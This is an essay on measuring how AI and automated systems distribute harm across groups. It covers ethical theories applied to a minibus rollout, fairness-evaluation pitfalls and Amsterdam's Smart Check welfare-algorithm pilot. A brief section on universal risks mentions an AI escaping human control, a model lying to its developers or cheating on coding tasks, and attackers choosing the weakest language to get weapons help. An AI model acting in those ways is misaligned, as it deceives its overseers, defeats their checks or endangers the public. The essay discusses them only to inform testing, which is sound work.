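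Even if the RAND estimate is right, it is an argument against delaying deployment, and reporting the distribution of harm doesn't require a delay. Waymo publishes crash rates for each city while its cars are on the road. A regulator could also ask for crash rates by age without taking any cars out of service. The RAND estimate is a serious objection to a rule that would keep the cars off the road until every group was equally safe.

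Kalra thought the right moment to put the cars on sale was probably somewhere between the two scenarios, rather than as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Harm concentrated on schoolchildren seems especially likely to cause such a backlash, so a company that wants a fast rollout has its own reason to find these failures early.

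Group rates also help people who care only about total harm. For example, a planner who wants to prevent the most injuries needs to know that a robotaxi mile prevents more injuries in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

### Two ways to introduce the same vehicles

Suppose a city of a million people has a limited number of driverless minibuses, which are safer than the human driving they replace. One district of 100,000 people has worse roads and poorer, less healthy residents than the rest of the city. Plan A keeps most of the minibuses on busy central routes. Plan B sends more of them to the district. The table gives the expected number of injuries a year, all equally severe, with the rate per 100,000 people in brackets.

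| | Rest of the city (900,000 people) | District (100,000 people) | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minibuses | 900 (100) | 200 (200) | 1,100 |
| Plan A | 540 (60) | 180 (180) | 720 |
| Plan B | 630 (70) | 120 (120) | 750 |

Both plans make everyone safer than having no minibuses. Plan A leads to 30 fewer injuries in total than plan B, but plan B has a lower injury rate in the worst-affected group. Utilitarians would choose plan A because they judge by total harm.

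The philosopher Derek Parfit described an alternative that he called the Priority View. As Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, put it, "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Compared with plan A, plan B prevents 60 injuries in the district and allows 90 more elsewhere. If preventing an injury in the district counts $w$ times as much as preventing one elsewhere, B is better when

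$$60w > 90, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 1.5$$

Parfit gives no value for $w$ and says we have to use our judgement. The answer also depends on what "worse off" means. If it means worse off over a whole life, the district's residents have a clear claim to priority. If it means worse off at the time, a person with a broken leg is badly off wherever they live, so the weight might be close to 1 and A would be the better choice. Parfit noticed the ambiguity but assumed in his examples that the same people were worse off in both senses.

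John Rawls's difference principle goes further than giving the worst-off group extra weight. It holds that inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (Rawls, 1999, *A Theory of Justice*). Applied to the minibuses, it favours B, because the district's rate is 120 under B instead of 180. But this applies the principle loosely, since Rawls wrote that it "applies primarily to the basic structure of society", meaning its main institutions, and not to one city's transport plan. The principle also concerns income, wealth and positions of power, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle* explains that Rawls identified the least advantaged by their income. The poorest group also has the most injuries in this example, but that won't always be so.

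Always favouring the worst-off group can cause far more harm to others than it prevents. Suppose plan C would reduce injuries in the district from 120 to 119 but leave injuries in the rest of the city at 900. A strict rule of minimising the worst-group rate would require choosing C over B, accepting 270 more injuries elsewhere to prevent one in the district. The economist John Harsanyi objected similarly to maximin, the rule of choosing whichever option has the best worst outcome. In Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, someone in New York has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, they must take the New York job because the plane to Chicago might crash.

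Rawls avoided calling his principle maximin, partly because people use that name for a rule about choice under uncertainty. He also thought that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help the worse-off too. In the example, the city could take the money it saves on treating 270 injuries and spend it on safer junctions in the district. A government might be able to do that, but a company choosing its service area usually can't.

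Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an action is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. To decide this, we compare people's complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. In an example from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006), a man named Jones is trapped in a television station and receiving very painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

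Plan A adds 60 per 100,000 to a district resident's yearly risk of injury compared with plan B, while plan B adds only 10 per 100,000 to the risk of someone elsewhere compared with plan A. The district resident has the stronger complaint, which favors plan B. But the result changes if we compare the people who actually get hurt. Plan A injures 60 people in the district who would have been safe under B, and plan B injures 90 people elsewhere who would have been safe under A. Each of them has the same complaint, an injury, so this comparison favors plan A because it injures fewer people.

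The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism describes one way to break such ties. After the equal complaints cancel out, 30 people elsewhere still have an unanswered complaint, which would favour A. The entry also describes Parfit's objection to comparing people only one at a time. Doing so could require giving one person 40 more years of life rather than giving that person and a million others 5 more years each, which Parfit calls clearly false.

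In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon also considers a principle that lets risky projects proceed if the people running them have taken a certain level of care. A person injured despite the precautions has a reason to reject the principle, but people who benefit from the project have a reason to reject a stricter one. For the minibuses, it therefore matters whether the city could have protected the district better at a reasonable cost, which nobody can judge without the district's injury rate.

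Engineers have already had to combine such principles in software. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published a driving planner that considers the total risk to road users, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Whoever decides how much each consideration counts is at least partly choosing between the theories.

Only a utilitarian could choose between plans A and B from the totals alone. The other three theories can't be applied without separate figures for the district, so a city that publishes only totals has in effect settled the moral question without discussing it. But none of the four theories requires equal rates, and under plan B the district's rate is still 1.7 times the rate elsewhere.

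### Making people equal by making some worse off

Plan D would also make the rates equal, by leaving the district's rate at 120 and letting the rate elsewhere rise to 120. The total would be 1,200 injuries, more than with no minibuses at all. Compared with plan B, plan D would make nobody safer and put 900,000 people in more danger.

Parfit used cases like this against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, plan D is better than plan B in at least one way, although it is better for nobody. He called this the Levelling Down Objection. People who hold the view can reply that they also care about total welfare and so would reject plan D overall. But Parfit (2012) later argued that this reply misses the point, because a moral theory can also be wrong about what counts as a reason. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians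 can resist the objection without giving up their view.

The Priority View avoids the problem because it bases priority on how badly off people are, not on how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. A group's rate is like a climber's altitude, and the gap between two groups' rates is like the distance between two climbers. On the Priority View, regulators should therefore pay most attention to the group rates.

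Levelling down happens in machine learning too. In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that many methods for making models fair reduce the gap between groups by making results worse for the group that was doing better, and sometimes for every group. They proposed instead setting minimum standards that a system must meet for each group.

In the minibus example, a ceiling of 130 injuries per 100,000 people would rule out plan A. Plans B, C and D would pass, and B has by far the lowest total. Setting a ceiling and then minimising the total would select plan B, avoiding both plan A's neglect of the district and the waste of plans C and D. But with a ceiling of 110, no plan would pass. If the city then cancelled the minibuses, the district's rate would stay at 200. A regulator setting a ceiling therefore needs to know what would happen to each group without the system.

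Some egalitarians object only to inequality that somebody has produced or could have prevented. On their view, a company isn't to blame for a district's old and dangerous junctions, but it owes people an explanation if its own choices add to the danger there. This view fits deployment choices well, and it gives companies a reason to justify a gap without requiring them to remove it regardless of the consequences.

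### Failures that threaten everyone

Kempermann and colleagues distinguish risks to individual users from universal and potentially catastrophic ones, such as cyberattacks or a model that manipulates people. If an AI system escaped human control, it would hardly matter whether the conversation that led to it was in English or Hindi. A critic could reasonably argue that testers' time is limited and should go to the dangers that could harm the most people.

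The critic is right about some tests of universal risks. A breakdown by users' age would reveal little about whether a model lies to its developers or cheats on programming tasks. Results for each kind of task would be more useful.

Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker can choose the language. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with weapons in response to 0.1% of requests in six languages and 5% in a seventh. If testers use all seven equally, the average is 0.8%. An attacker who tries them all will soon settle on the seventh, so the worst language largely determines how well the safeguard protects everyone, including people who don't speak it. Developers might reasonably give the exact figures to regulators but not the public, since attackers could use a published table to find the weakest language.

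### What a gap can and can't show

A gap in scores between groups does not necessarily mean that a system is unfair, and Pfohl and colleagues argue that a system can also be unfair when the scores are equal. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups have an illness, but doctors record every case in one group and only half in the other. A tool that reproduces the doctors' records perfectly will score 100% for both groups, yet miss 50 of the 100 sick people in the second. Further testing against the same records would not reveal this, so evaluators need to know, or find out, how the records went wrong.

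A gap between two groups may arise because they have a different mix of ages or illnesses, even if the same symptoms indicate the same risk in both. It may also arise because the same symptoms indicate different risks in each group. One way to distinguish these causes is to add each person's group to the model's inputs and see whether its predictions improve. In the census experiments by Pfohl's team, this improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every racial and ethnic group, but made little difference to predictions of income. The insurance model was therefore missing something about how the groups differed, which its developers could try to correct.

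Reweighting the results can also help, and Pfohl and colleagues advise testers to use their knowledge of the subject to choose what to adjust for. A regulator that fined developers for every gap would punish some whose systems were as accurate as the data allowed, and would miss systems like the one trained on incomplete records. These are reasons to explain the figures, but outsiders can't start looking for the cause of a gap unless the developer publishes them.

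### Private data and chosen groups

To report results by ethnicity or health, testers need that information about people. A list of welfare claimants by nationality, for example, could do serious damage if it leaked or if officials used it for something else. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that the design of such an evaluation can help or harm people, including those whose data the testers use. They want testers to document their design choices and the reasons for them.

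How much private data an evaluation needs depends on the test. Testing a chatbot in Hausa requires Hausa prompts and competent judges, but no users' private data. Researchers can also invent user profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did. A hospital or welfare office needs records about real people, but it can keep them in-house and publish only totals, provided no group is so small that readers could identify someone.

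If developers know which groups the published table will include, they can tune their systems for those groups and neglect others. This can happen without intent to deceive, as with the pedestrian detector whose extra training narrowed some gaps and widened another. Developers who choose the groups themselves can also leave out those with embarrassing results. *SHARP* warns that developers' audits of their own systems are prone to incomplete coverage and conflicts of interest. An outside tester could keep some groups secret until after the test and change them from year to year. Such tests would cost more, and small groups might still provide too few cases for a clear result.

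### Amsterdam tries to correct a gap before launch

Amsterdam tried to remove a gap between groups before using an algorithm on the public. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would pick out welfare applications worth investigating. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, so a wrong flag can be distressing even if the person keeps their benefits. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

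The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and the city's breakdown of its results by group. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or nationality, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. When the city tested it on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the results were worse for people without Dutch nationality on three of four measures.

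| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measures are connected:

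$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that were wrong}$$

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share with nothing wrong} \times \text{share of those people flagged}$$

By these figures, about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the others had nothing wrong with them. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. An honest applicant without Dutch nationality could therefore complain of unequal treatment even if the model met the city's standard.

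A more accurate model could reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The formulas only rule out equality on all four measures, and only when the model still makes false flags and the share of applicants with nothing wrong differs between groups.

The city's model was at first almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. To correct this gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants,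 which the city hadn't tried to correct, grew.

The city then piloted the model on new applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In the first test, it had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

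Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would account for the extra investigations but not for the new bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce the same relative difference only about one time in 30.

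In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Because the pilot measured each group in live use, the city found out before any permanent adoption that the correction had not held. The register was less reliable, since its entry, last changed in September 2025, still said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

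The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the experiment regardless of its error rates. It wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reporting rates by group can't resolve this kind of objection, which is to using the system at all. This attitude may be common among people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even the promise of a right of appeal raised recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

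When the pilot ended, caseworkers took over the screening again. The city had checked their decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model had been in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, although the Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application. Without that comparison, nobody can say with confidence which process treated applicants more equally. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
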